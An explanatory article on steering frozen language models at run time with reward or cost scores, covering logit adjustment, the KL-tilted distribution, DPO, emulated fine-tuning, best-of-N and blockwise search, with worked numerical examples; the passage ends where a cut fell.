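# Steering language models with a cost function at run time

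## What is a run-time objective, and where can it act?

A run-time objective is a score that a system uses during generation to steer a language model's text. The score can come from a neural network trained on people's judgements or from something as crude as a hand-written list of words. Text that scores well becomes more likely to reach the user, but the language model itself doesn't change.

The more familiar way to change a model's behaviour is further training, which alters its weights, the (often billions of) numbers that turn input into output. Steering at run time leaves the weights frozen, so switching the score off restores the original behaviour. The frozen model is called the base model because steering starts from it, and p0(y|x) is the probability it gives to answer y after prompt x. A base model in this sense may well be a finished chat model, although many researchers keep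 the term for a model that has had no chat training.

### From prompt to text

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The color of the sky". The model adds "is", then takes the longer text as input and adds "blue". Because each new token becomes part of the input, a small change early in an answer can affect everything after it.

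Within a step, the network first turns the text so far into a hidden state, a long list of numbers. A final layer converts the hidden state into one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then makes probabilities out of the logits: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. In their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), Jurafsky and Martin work this through for a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for":

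| Next word | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 |

A decoding method then picks the next token using these probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, here "all", and tends to give generic, repetitive text. Most systems instead draw a token at random according to the probabilities, after adjusting them to avoid very unlikely tokens. One adjustment is temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59. Two other adjustments, described in the survey *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), remove the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

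These settings already change the output of a frozen model, but they don't depend on what the text says. A low temperature makes "all" even more likely because it was already the most likely word, regardless of its meaning or its effect on the sentence. A run-time objective adds a separate evaluation of the text.

### Four places to steer

Suppose a user types: "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What should I do?" The company running the assistant wants it to favour friendly solutions. The company could intervene in four places.

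**The instructions.** The company can put a sentence in front of the question, such as "Suggest talking to people before involving the authorities." Jurafsky and Martin describe this kind of text, the system prompt, as "silently prepended" to whatever the user writes. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words. Adding this text changes what the model has to continue, but not its weights. Documents that a search component pastes into the input act at the same point.

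**The hidden state.** The system can add a vector to the hidden state before the model converts it to logits. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) does this just before the final layer, which computes the logits as Wh + b from the hidden state h, with W and b frozen. Adding a vector u to h therefore changes the logits by exactly Wu. Because the hidden state has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, this method cannot produce some next-token distributions. Other methods add their vector in earlier layers, where its effect passes through the rest of the network and is harder to predict.

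**The logits.** The system can also leave the hidden state alone and adjust the token scores directly. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, writes the general rule as:

new logit = old logit + λ × score

Here λ sets the strength. Say the answer has got as far as "First," and the model has four continuations in play, with the same logits as in the textbook example. A hypothetical objective gives each one a cost for hostility between 0 and 1, and the system subtracts twice that cost:

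| Continuation | Old logit | Cost | New logit | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| complain | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| talk | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| record | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| retaliate | −0.5 | 1.0 | −2.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

"Talk" becomes more likely than "complain", and "retaliate" becomes rare but stays possible. "Record" becomes slightly more likely even though it has a cost, because softmax probabilities depend only on tokens' relative scores, and the scores of competing tokens fell more.

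Finally, the objective can act on **the choice among candidates**. The system lets the unmodified base model generate several complete answers, scores each one, and shows the user only the one that scores best. For example, if three answers suggest calling the council and a fourth, which scores best, suggests putting a note through the neighbour's door, the user sees only the fourth. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) distinguishes these sequence-level methods, which compare whole responses, from token-level methods, which modify next-token probabilities.

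Surveys classify these methods differently. Wang and colleagues sort them into prompting, manipulation of the hidden state, and decoding. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by whether they act before, during or after decoding, which puts methods that act on hidden states in the same group as those that act on logits. This second division is useful in practice because it reflects what access a method needs. Anyone who can send text to a model can change its instructions or pick among its answers, but changing what happens during decoding often requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model.

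### A score, a fixed vector and a hidden instruction

You cannot tell whether a system has an objective just by knowing where it intervenes. The clearest example is the hidden state, which researchers have steered both with and without an objective.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) steers a model without a run-time objective. For each value in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as benevolence and security, the researchers produced text that expresses the value and text that goes against it, and from these computed one steering vector per layer. At run time, the system adds the stored vectors for the two selected values, at a fixed strength, in layers 15 to 21. It doesn't score the answer during generation, so it can't detect when the vectors push a particular reply in a silly direction.

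*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* also works on the hidden state, but it uses an external evaluator that gives each finished response a reward. The method looks for vectors, a separate one for each position in the text, that raise the reward while keeping the output close to the base model's. This is a run-time objective in the full sense, and the evaluator can even be a black box that returns only a number.

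A hidden instruction, like the fixed vector, is not a run-time objective. "Be friendly" may well express what the company wants, but it doesn't score anything. The model continues the text, and the result may or may not be friendly.

Some cases fall in between. *Amortized Latent Steering* (2025) computes a single vector in advance, from the average difference between the hidden states of successful and unsuccessful attempts at a problem. During generation, it applies the vector when the hidden state drifts away from the region associated with success. The method monitors the text in progress to a limited extent but always pushes in the same direction, so it seems fairest to call it a fixed vector with a trigger.

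A designer can put two scores on one scale and trade them off, or set a limit on one of them. A score also brings a risk that a fixed vector doesn't have in the same form. A system that searches hard for high-scoring text may find text that scores well but lacks the quality the score is meant to measure.

### How reward and cost models learn to score

A hand-written objective is enough for some goals, such as avoiding forbidden words, which a program can count. Nobody has a comparable formula for "helpful" or "considerate", and Sun and van der Schaar point out that text generation, unlike a game, has no external signal for winning. Developers therefore usually learn the score from data. A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number that is higher for better answers, while a cost model's output is higher for worse ones. When used as a single objective,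 the two are interchangeable, since a cost is a reward with its sign reversed.

The data mostly consist of comparisons. People find it hard to say that an answer deserves 7.3 out of 10, and much easier to say which of two answers they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such choices to scores. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) state it in *Alignment-Aware Decoding* as follows, for answers y1 and y2 to prompt x:

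P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In the barking dog example, suppose a half-trained reward model gives 2.0 to the answer about the friendly note and 0.5 to the answer about calling the council. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that 82% of judges would prefer the note. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator chose the note, the loss is about 0.20 and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the annotator chose the council, the loss is about 1.70 and training pushes the scores closer together, more than four times as strongly. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle into an ordering that predicts human choices reasonably well.

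The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. A reward model of this kind can therefore rank answers to a prompt, but its zero point is arbitrary, so its scores don't show whether the better of two answers is any good.

This is a serious gap for safety, because a designer will often want to set a limit that the cost must never exceed. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a training method that learns helpfulness and harmlessness from separate sets of comparisons, fills the gap by also asking annotators to label each answer safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes out the resulting loss for the cost model c, which has two parts. The Bradley-Terry term pushes the more harmful answer of a pair to the higher cost. The second part adds −log σ(s × c) for each answer, with s = 1 if the answer is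 unsafe and s = −1 if it is safe. This pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so zero becomes the boundary between safe and unsafe.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the comparisons still do harm. When both answers in a pair are harmless, the Bradley-Terry term has to give one of them the higher cost, so a benign answer may get an unsafe score just because it was paired with a safer one. The paper therefore drops comparisons for the cost model and trains it only to classify. The warning is sound, but the loss does not make the error inevitable, since two harmless answers with costs of −1 and −4 satisfy both the ordering and the boundary. How often a trained cost model makes this error will depend on the data and on the relative weight of the two terms.

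### Two words with two meanings

"Value" can mean a human value, such as honesty or security, as it does in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a value function takes an unfinished answer and predicts the score the finished one will get. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) trains a network to do this, using scores from a reward model that rates complete answers, and then uses the network's predictions to steer individual tokens. Value functions are useful because an ordinary reward model has little text to judge after three words. They need not involve ethics; a value function for arithmetic would predict whether the sum will come out right.

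"Cost" is just as ambiguous. It can mean the quantity that an objective penalises, as in a cost model, or the computing and labour that a method requires. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses the second sense in its passage on "inference-time steering cost". One of the methods it compares needs a separate round of fine-tuning for every concept, others need 144 generated examples per concept to fit a vector, and a prompt needs one sentence. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, also mean computation when they list a "decoding cost" of 3.4 times normal for one base model and 1.03 times for a much larger one. Both used the same small scoring network, which accounted for a smaller share of the computation with the larger base model.

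### Names and history

As of December 2026, no established published method is called "cost-function-based value steering". The name would be confusing because a reader could take it to mean either steering towards human values by penalising bad text or steering with a value function that predicts future cost.

The broadest current names for this research are inference-time alignment and test-time alignment. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes much of the work as reward-guided search, a search for outputs that a learned reward model rates highly. Berdoz and colleagues also list controlled decoding, value-guided search, energy-based decoding (where "energy" is a cost to lower) and emulated fine-tuning, which takes its token scores from the difference between a model before and after alignment training. Older papers use the term weighted decoding.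 Pan and colleagues' "training-free alignment" is broader than all of these because it includes prompting, which doesn't involve scoring.

Run-time objectives predate chat assistants. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) traces weighted decoding to work from 2017 and 2018 that used word lists and small classifiers, and cites a 2019 finding that it often made text less fluent and coherent. The paper's own method used a topic word list or a tiny sentiment classifier to guide a frozen GPT-2. By 2021 several groups were adjusting token probabilities with small auxiliary models, mostly to reduce toxicity or control sentiment. In 2023 Deng and Raffel replaced the probability that a text belongs to a class with a graded reward. The reward came from a network trained to score every prefix of a text as well as the whole. Around the same time, work on controlled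 decoding adopted the goals of alignment training, and general human preference replaced toxicity and sentiment as the usual thing to score.

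## How does it relate to reward models and retraining?

Developers have mostly used reward models for retraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Given the same score and base model, RLHF and run-time steering can target the same distribution over answers.

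### The objective

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a model trained on reward alone maximises expected reward by giving the single highest-scoring answer a probability of 1. This happens even when the reward captures people's preferences perfectly, so a better reward model wouldn't help. In practice, the text becomes repetitive and less fluent.

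RLHF therefore charges the model for moving away from where it started. For each prompt x, training looks for the distribution p that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(p ‖ p0)

The last term is the KL divergence, the average of log(p(y|x) / p0(y|x)) over answers y drawn from p. It is zero if p and p0 are identical, and it grows as p puts more probability on answers that the base model rarely gives. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a smaller β permits stronger steering. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty is also useful because it keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

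### Deriving the tilted distribution

This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. With a cost c in place of a reward, the task is to minimise expected cost + β × KL(p ‖ p0). Dividing by β doesn't change which p is best, and leaves the average, over answers drawn from p, of

log(p(y|x) / p0(y|x)) + c(x, y)/β

Since c/β equals −log exp(−c/β), the two terms combine into one logarithm:

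log( p(y|x) / [p0(y|x) × exp(−c(x, y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1 over all answers. Call its actual sum Z(x), and divide by it:

p*(y|x) = p0(y|x) × exp(−c(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(p ‖ p*) − log Z(x). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*. The best p is therefore p*, the tilted distribution. To get p*, we shrink each of the base model's probabilities according to the cost of that output, then rescale them to add up to 1.

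Suppose the base model has only three answers to the question about the barking dog:

| Answer | Base probability | Cost | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the police. | 0.6 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Call the council. | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Talk to your neighbour. | 0.1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At β = 1 the three weights are 0.6 × e^(−2) ≈ 0.081, 0.3 × e^(−1) ≈ 0.110 and 0.1 × e^0 = 0.1. They add up to Z ≈ 0.292, and dividing each weight by Z gives the fourth column.

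The tilted distribution's expected cost and divergence add up to 1.23, which is lower than the totals for the obvious alternatives. The unmodified base model has an expected cost of 1.5 and no divergence, for a total of 1.50. A model that always outputs "Talk to your neighbour" has no cost but a divergence of log 10, for a total of 2.30.

At β = 1, the council is still more likely than the neighbour, although it costs more. Berdoz and colleagues show that, in general, the ideal solution gives the worse of two answers a higher probability whenever the base model's log-ratio in favour of that answer exceeds the difference in score divided by β. Here the base model makes the council three times as likely, and log 3 ≈ 1.10 is more than 1. The neighbour becomes more likely only once β falls below about 0.91. This happens even though the costs are right, because the objective penalises departures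 from the base model, so the base model's probabilities still influence the target.

### Two routes to the same target

RLHF adjusts the model's weights so that the model approximates the tilted distribution p*. By the derivation above, the objective's value for any distribution p is exactly β × KL(p ‖ p*) below the maximum, so training that improves the objective also moves the model closer to p*. A run-time method leaves p0 unchanged and tries to draw samples from p*.

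Korbak and colleagues compare this to Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior belief using evidence. The base model is the prior, exp(−c/β) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the updated belief. When statisticians can't compute the updated belief exactly, they typically either fit a simpler distribution to it, as RLHF does, or draw samples that behave as if they came from it, as decoding-time methods do. The comparison distinguishes choosing the wrong target distribution, because the score doesn't capture what people want, from approximating the right one badly.

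The simplest sampling method is rejection. If no cost is below zero, the system can draft an answer with the base model, keep it with probability exp(−c/β), and otherwise start again. The answers it keeps follow the tilted distribution exactly. This takes 1/Z drafts on average, which is 3.4 in the example at β = 1 and 6.6 at β = 0.5, but if only one answer in a million is acceptable, the system will need about a million drafts. Best-of-N limits the number of drafts by making a fixed number and returning the best one, but it doesn't sample exactly from the tilted distribution.

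### The exact value function

It would be far cheaper to steer each token correctly the first time. The tilted distribution does have next-token probabilities, and one can find them by adding up p* over every answer that begins with a given piece of text. The result is

p*(token | text so far) = p0(token | text so far) × W(text with token) / W(text so far)

where W(text) is the average of exp(−c/β) over all the ways the base model might finish that text, weighted by how likely it is to finish it that way. The exact value function is V = β log W. It puts W on the same scale as a reward, so the correct adjustment is to add V/β to each token's logit. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, use the standard name "soft value function" and leave out the factor β in front.

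In the example, two of the three answers begin with "Call", so its base probability is 0.9. At β = 1, exp(−c/β) averages about 0.21 over those two answers and is 1 for "Talk". The formula lowers the probability of "Call" from 0.9 to 0.66, which is the sum of the tilted probabilities of the police and council answers.

V differs from the expected score. After "Call", the base model's average cost is 1.67, so the expected score is −1.67, but the exact V at β = 0.5 is −1.43. V is higher because it averages exp(−c/β), which gives extra weight to good continuations. This weighting is appropriate because the steered model will also be steered on the next word and will mostly go on to the council. A method that used the plain average would give "Call" a probability of 0.24 instead of the correct 0.34.

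This is easy to calculate with three answers. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to write, there are about 10^470 possible continuations, and the system would need the average for every candidate token at every step. Token-level methods replace the exact value with an approximation that takes less compute, often the output of a trained network, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* accordingly calls its own token-level version a heuristic.

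Hwang and colleagues tested an approximate value function in a sampler that runs several attempts at a task in parallel. At chosen steps, the sampler tends to drop attempts with low scores from a value network and duplicate those with high scores. With the exact value function, the results would converge on the tilted distribution as the number of attempts grew. They trained the network on the plain sum of later rewards, accepting some bias, and this did well compared with the exact target, which takes more computation.

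They then compared sampling with retraining on SciWorld, a benchmark of simulated science experiments. Both methods started from the same small model, Qwen-2.5-3B. With 25 parallel attempts, the sampler scored higher than the version retrained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that also uses a KL penalty. The comparison favors the sampler because its score is that of whichever attempt earned the highest reward from the environment itself. The GRPO scores came from an earlier paper. The experiment is decent evidence that sampling can score as well as training on such a task, but it doesn't show that the two produce the same distribution.

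A poor value estimate can also make results worse. On TextCraft, a crafting game, the stronger model GPT-5.1 scored 0.79 with the value network and 0.89 when the researchers took the best of 15 unsteered attempts. They suspect that GPT-5.1's attempts were too uniform to train the network well, and that the network therefore sometimes discarded good attempts.

### How a retrained model contains a reward

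The formula for the tilted distribution also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward r = −c gives

r(x, y) = β log(p*(y|x) / p0(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Anyone who has the base model and the ideal retrained model can therefore recover the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. In the example at β = 1, the log-ratios for the three answers are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Subtracting 1.23 from each gives −2, −1 and 0, which are the original costs with their signs reversed.

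Rafailov and colleagues built a training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), on this observation. Because log Z(x) is the same for both answers in a comparison, it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO can then train the language model directly on people's comparisons by minimising

−log σ( β log(p(y1|x) / p0(y1|x)) − β log(p(y2|x) / p0(y2|x)) )

where y1 is the answer the annotator preferred. This is the ordinary loss for a reward model, with the log-ratio in the place of the reward. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, and in 2023, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat standard RLHF at summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

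The log-ratio is an implicit reward, and for run-time steering its most useful property appears at the level of single tokens. Rearranging the next-token formula from the previous section gives

log(p*(token | text) / p0(token | text)) = (V(text with token) − V(text)) / β

In the ideal case, running the tuned and untuned models side by side shows how much each token changes the exact value. This doesn't require enumerating continuations, because training has already averaged over them.

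*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to any fine-tuned model, however its developers trained it. Every such model is the ideal solution for the reward defined by its own log-ratio. This is true by construction, so it doesn't guarantee that the implicit reward matches what the developers wanted, but other systems can still use that reward.

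### Steering with the difference between two models

Mitchell and colleagues use a small pair of models to steer a large one. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, scores each token as

log p(large base) + log p(small tuned) − log p(small base)

and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Their illustration is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model understands that the user wants a place but doesn't know the right city. The large base model knows the city but might just as well continue with the year. The difference between the two small models raises the probability of places in general, and the large model's knowledge favours the correct one.

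The researchers tested this on three families of models, including Llama 2, with a small model of 7 billion parameters and a large one of up to 180 billion. On average, the combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned one. Helpfulness improved less and depended more on tuning at large scale. These results are based on GPT-4's judgement. In a check on 100 answers, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error. The researchers re-examined 30 of the disagreements and agreed with GPT-4 in 77% of them, so human annotators would probably have been less reliable judges.

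Running three models is slow, but for most tokens the small tuned model alone makes nearly the same choice as the combination. On one set of questions, having the small model draft several tokens for the others to check raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the output. The large model alone ran at 9.3 tokens per second.

Where emulated fine-tuning transfers a reward between models, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, change how strongly it acts. Developers normally have to retrain a model for each β they want to try. Liu and colleagues proved that the ideal models for different values of β are all mixtures of the same two ingredients. If p* is the ideal model for β, then the one for β/w is proportional to

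p0^(1−w) × p*^w

Setting w = 0 gives the base model, w = 1 gives the tuned model, and a larger w extrapolates beyond the tuning. In the barking-dog example, squaring the β = 1 probabilities, dividing by the base probabilities and rescaling gives 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. These are the correct values for β = 0.5, even though the calculation doesn't use the costs.

Their method, DeRa, applies the same mixture one token at a time:

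new logits = w × tuned logits + (1 − w) × base logits

This is an approximation, because rescaling at every token isn't the same as rescaling once over whole answers. In the example, rescaling token by token gives 0.06, 0.23 and 0.71, a slight overshoot. The errors could add up over the hundreds of tokens in a real answer.

Liu and colleagues trained a summarisation model at β = 0.1, used DeRa to imitate values from 0.2 down to 0.01, and also retrained the model at those values for comparison. Another language model judged summaries of 1,000 texts, and the imitated and retrained models generally performed alike, even at values far from 0.1. The DeRa results also indicated that 0.1 had been too high, which retraining confirmed.

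Extrapolating too far can garble the output. Asked how to make a fake credit card, a 7-billion-parameter chat model gave instructions at w = 0 and refused firmly at w = 1, but at w = 10 the words of its refusal began to run together. DeRa doubles the time and memory that generation needs, so Liu and colleagues suggest also using it to find a promising β and then retraining the model once with that value.

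Berdoz and colleagues drop the base model's preferences altogether. They object that even an ideally tuned model keeps some of the base model's tendencies, as in the council example. Their method, Alignment-Aware Decoding, picks the token with the highest log-ratio between a DPO-trained model and the model it started from. On its own, this rule produces nonsense, because a tiny absolute increase in a very rare token's probability can give it an enormous ratio. The method therefore considers only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the DPO model's most probable token. In the barking-dog example at β = 1, it would select talking to the neighbour. It searches for high implicit reward rather than sampling from the tilted distribution.

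Across six preference datasets and four models, Alignment-Aware Decoding scored higher than the alternatives in the main experiments, which used a lightweight form of DPO training. In one of those settings, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a reward model scored the method's answers above those from the DPO model's ordinary greedy decoding 72% of the time. Human raters, judging answers from a model of the same size trained on the same dataset, preferred the method's answers 58.7% of the time. The study collected 502 judgements over four such comparisons, so this margin may be only borderline statistically significant. Even so, the reward model seems to overstate the gain.

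The advantage also shrank when the researchers applied DPO to all the weights, with at least one other method scoring higher in 4 of 12 settings. Results were mixed on models trained with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in classic RLHF. Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to PPO not preserving the gap in probabilities that their method uses. Their method generates text at roughly half the normal speed on a single graphics processor.

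### Where the equivalence ends

The mixed results with PPO are a reminder that the equations describe an ideal model that no training run quite reaches. A network may be unable to represent the tilted distribution exactly, and training stops before it has found the best weights. *Conditioning Predictive Models (2023)* cautions that such limiting results only suggest what happens in practice. It cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit KL penalty increased the measured reward at a given KL divergence, but not the true reward. If that holds generally, following the exact objective matters less for quality than the theory suggests.

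Run-time steering can also fail when it relies on a reward model trained only on complete answers. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model can give any score to an unfinished answer, because its training doesn't constrain those scores. In the worst case, it outputs zero until the last token, so a system that relies on it does no steering before then. Real networks probably behave better, but the training doesn't guarantee it.

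To address this, Rashid and colleagues also train the reward model on unfinished answers, labelling the opening of a preferred answer as preferred. In their experiments, this performed about as well as DPO and PPO. However, they showed that the resulting next-token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two different RLHF solutions, one for texts of the current length and one for texts a token shorter. The steered model therefore doesn't correspond to any single retrained model.

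Neither retraining nor steering at run time can correct a bad score. Suppose the cost model wrongly gives "Call the police" a cost of 0. At β = 0.5, the tilted distribution then raises that answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.81, when it should be 0.07. A perfect training run and a perfect sampler would both reproduce the mistake, and a smaller β would make it worse. Some error is hard to avoid because the people whose choices train the score sometimes disagree. Korbak and colleagues note that in two early RLHF projects, annotators agreed with one another on 68% and 72% of comparisons.

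## What happens when the objective picks among sampled candidates?

The simplest way to use a score at run time is to sample several answers from the base model and keep the one with the best score. This works only if the samples include a good answer and the scorer ranks it highest.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N answers independently from the base model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. In the barking-dog example, the police, the council and the neighbour have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Best-of-4 returns the police only if all four samples suggest the police, which happens with probability 0.6^4 ≈ 0.13. It returns the neighbour if at least one sample suggests the neighbour, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 0.34.

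| N | Police | Council | Neighbour | KL divergence from base model | log N − (N−1)/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.29 | 3.17 |

Only the ranking of the answers matters here. If calling the police had a cost of 200 instead of 2, the table would stay the same. That suits reward models whose scores have no natural zero, but a disastrous answer counts as no worse than a mediocre one with the same rank.

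The last column is a widely used formula for how far best-of-N moves the model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound on the KL divergence, although many earlier papers had given it as the exact value. The formula comes from an idealised case in which every answer has its own score and a tiny probability. Let u be an answer's percentile in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to land at any percentile, while the best of N samples has density N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over best-of-N samples, which is log N + (N−1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/N, so the KL divergence is log N − (N−1)/N.

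Real models can generate the same answer twice, and a duplicate gives best-of-N nothing new to choose from. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely answers. At most, best-of-N can always return the better one, so its divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, but the formula keeps growing with N. The gap is small for long answers, because repeats are rare. It is at most 2N(N−1) times the probability of the model's most likely answer, so if that probability is one in a million, the formula is off by at most about 0.008 at N = 64.

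The bound grows slowly, reaching 5.9 at N = 1,000, so best-of-N stays fairly close to the base model. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-N gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than reinforcement learning did. They also prove that its answer outscores a single base-model answer at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 80% for N = 4 and 98% for N = 64. These scores come from the reward model, and users may prefer the other answer.

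### Less greedy ways to choose

Soft best-of-N also draws N answers, but picks one at random with probabilities proportional to exp(−c/β). Suppose the four sampled answers are the police (twice), the council and the neighbour. At β = 1, the system returns the neighbour 61% of the time, the council 22% and the police 17%. The method approaches ordinary best-of-N as β shrinks towards zero and sampling from the base model as β grows.

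Soft best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution as the number of samples grows. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, quote a bound on the remaining KL divergence. For the barking dog at β = 1, the bound is 0.18 with four samples and 0.01 with 64.

Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and β. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents Best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. The method draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-N with that many samples. If the scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 higher than that of the tilted distribution with the same average score.

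Rejection sampling has no fixed N, so the number of drafts it will take is unknown in advance. A working system therefore needs a limit and returns the best draft so far when it reaches it, which makes this otherwise exact method approximate too.

### The coverage limit

None of these methods can return an answer that the base model didn't write, so a better scorer doesn't help when none of the samples is good. If a good answer has a probability of 0.01, the chance that it appears at least once in N samples is 1 − 0.99^N. For 64 samples that is about 47%, and it takes 299 samples to reach 95%. If the probability is 0.001, 64 samples contain a good answer only 6% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 samples.

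### Selecting block by block

One way around the limit is to select before the full response is written. Blockwise best-of-N draws several candidates for the next stretch of text, keeps the one with the best score, and continues from there.

Suppose a good answer has four blocks and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.316, and so all four with probability 0.01. Best-of-64 over whole answers succeeds 47% of the time. Drawing 64 candidates for each block generates the same number of tokens and almost certainly produces a good candidate for every block. This makes the strong assumption that the scorer can recognise a good block before seeing the rest of the answer. Still, Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise selection generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many candidates per block as best-of-N needs per answer.

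*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) samples more candidates for the start of an answer than for the rest, on the theory that the first words largely determine whether the answer will be harmless or cheerful. Each answer has four blocks of 32 tokens, or 64 tokens for maths. An even schedule draws 30 candidates per block. A front-loaded one draws, for example, 64, 32, 16 and 8, and a back-loaded one reverses the order. Each schedule generates as many tokens as best-of-30 over whole answers.

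They tested eight models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task. GPT-4.1 compared each steered answer with an unsteered answer from the same model. Averaged over the eight models, the steered answers won this percentage of the time:

| Task | Best-of-30 | Back-loaded | Even | Front-loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | 70.5 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 76.9 |
| Harmlessness (HarmfulQA) | 79.1 | 83.3 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
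| Positive film reviews (IMDb) | 80.8 | 80.2 | 84.7 | 86.1 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 55.1 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.4 |

Most of the improvement over best-of-30 comes from selecting in blocks; front-loading adds only one to two points over the even schedule. These are averages, and results differ widely between models. On maths, Mistral-7B rose from 54% with best-of-30 to 77% with front-loading, while Pythia-6.9B fell from 22% to 19%.

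The maths figures measure how often GPT-4.1 preferred an answer, not how often the answer was correct. GPT-4.1 had to pick a winner even when both answers were wrong, and when both were right it was instructed to strongly favour the longer, more detailed one. Quamar and colleagues also report that steered small models beat the far larger Llama-405B on HH-RLHF, with Mistral-7B's win rate rising from 44% to 74%. In that comparison, the judge considered only harmlessness, so a small model could win with a less useful answer.

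Methods that generate the same number of tokens can also differ in waiting time. Best-of-30 can generate all its answers in parallel and score them once, while the blockwise version has to stop and score after every block.

Front-loading draws the most samples early, when the score of an unfinished answer is least predictive of its final score. On 50 prompts, the correlation between the two was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. But early candidates also differ more in score, so extra samples give a wider range to choose from. The variance fell by over 75% between the first block and the fourth. The results suggest that this wider range usually matters more than the weaker predictions, at least with these scorers.

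### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Blockwise best-of-N commits to a single draft after each block and can't go back. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps several drafts going at once. Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied a version with learned guidance to language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. In its basic form, the procedure is:

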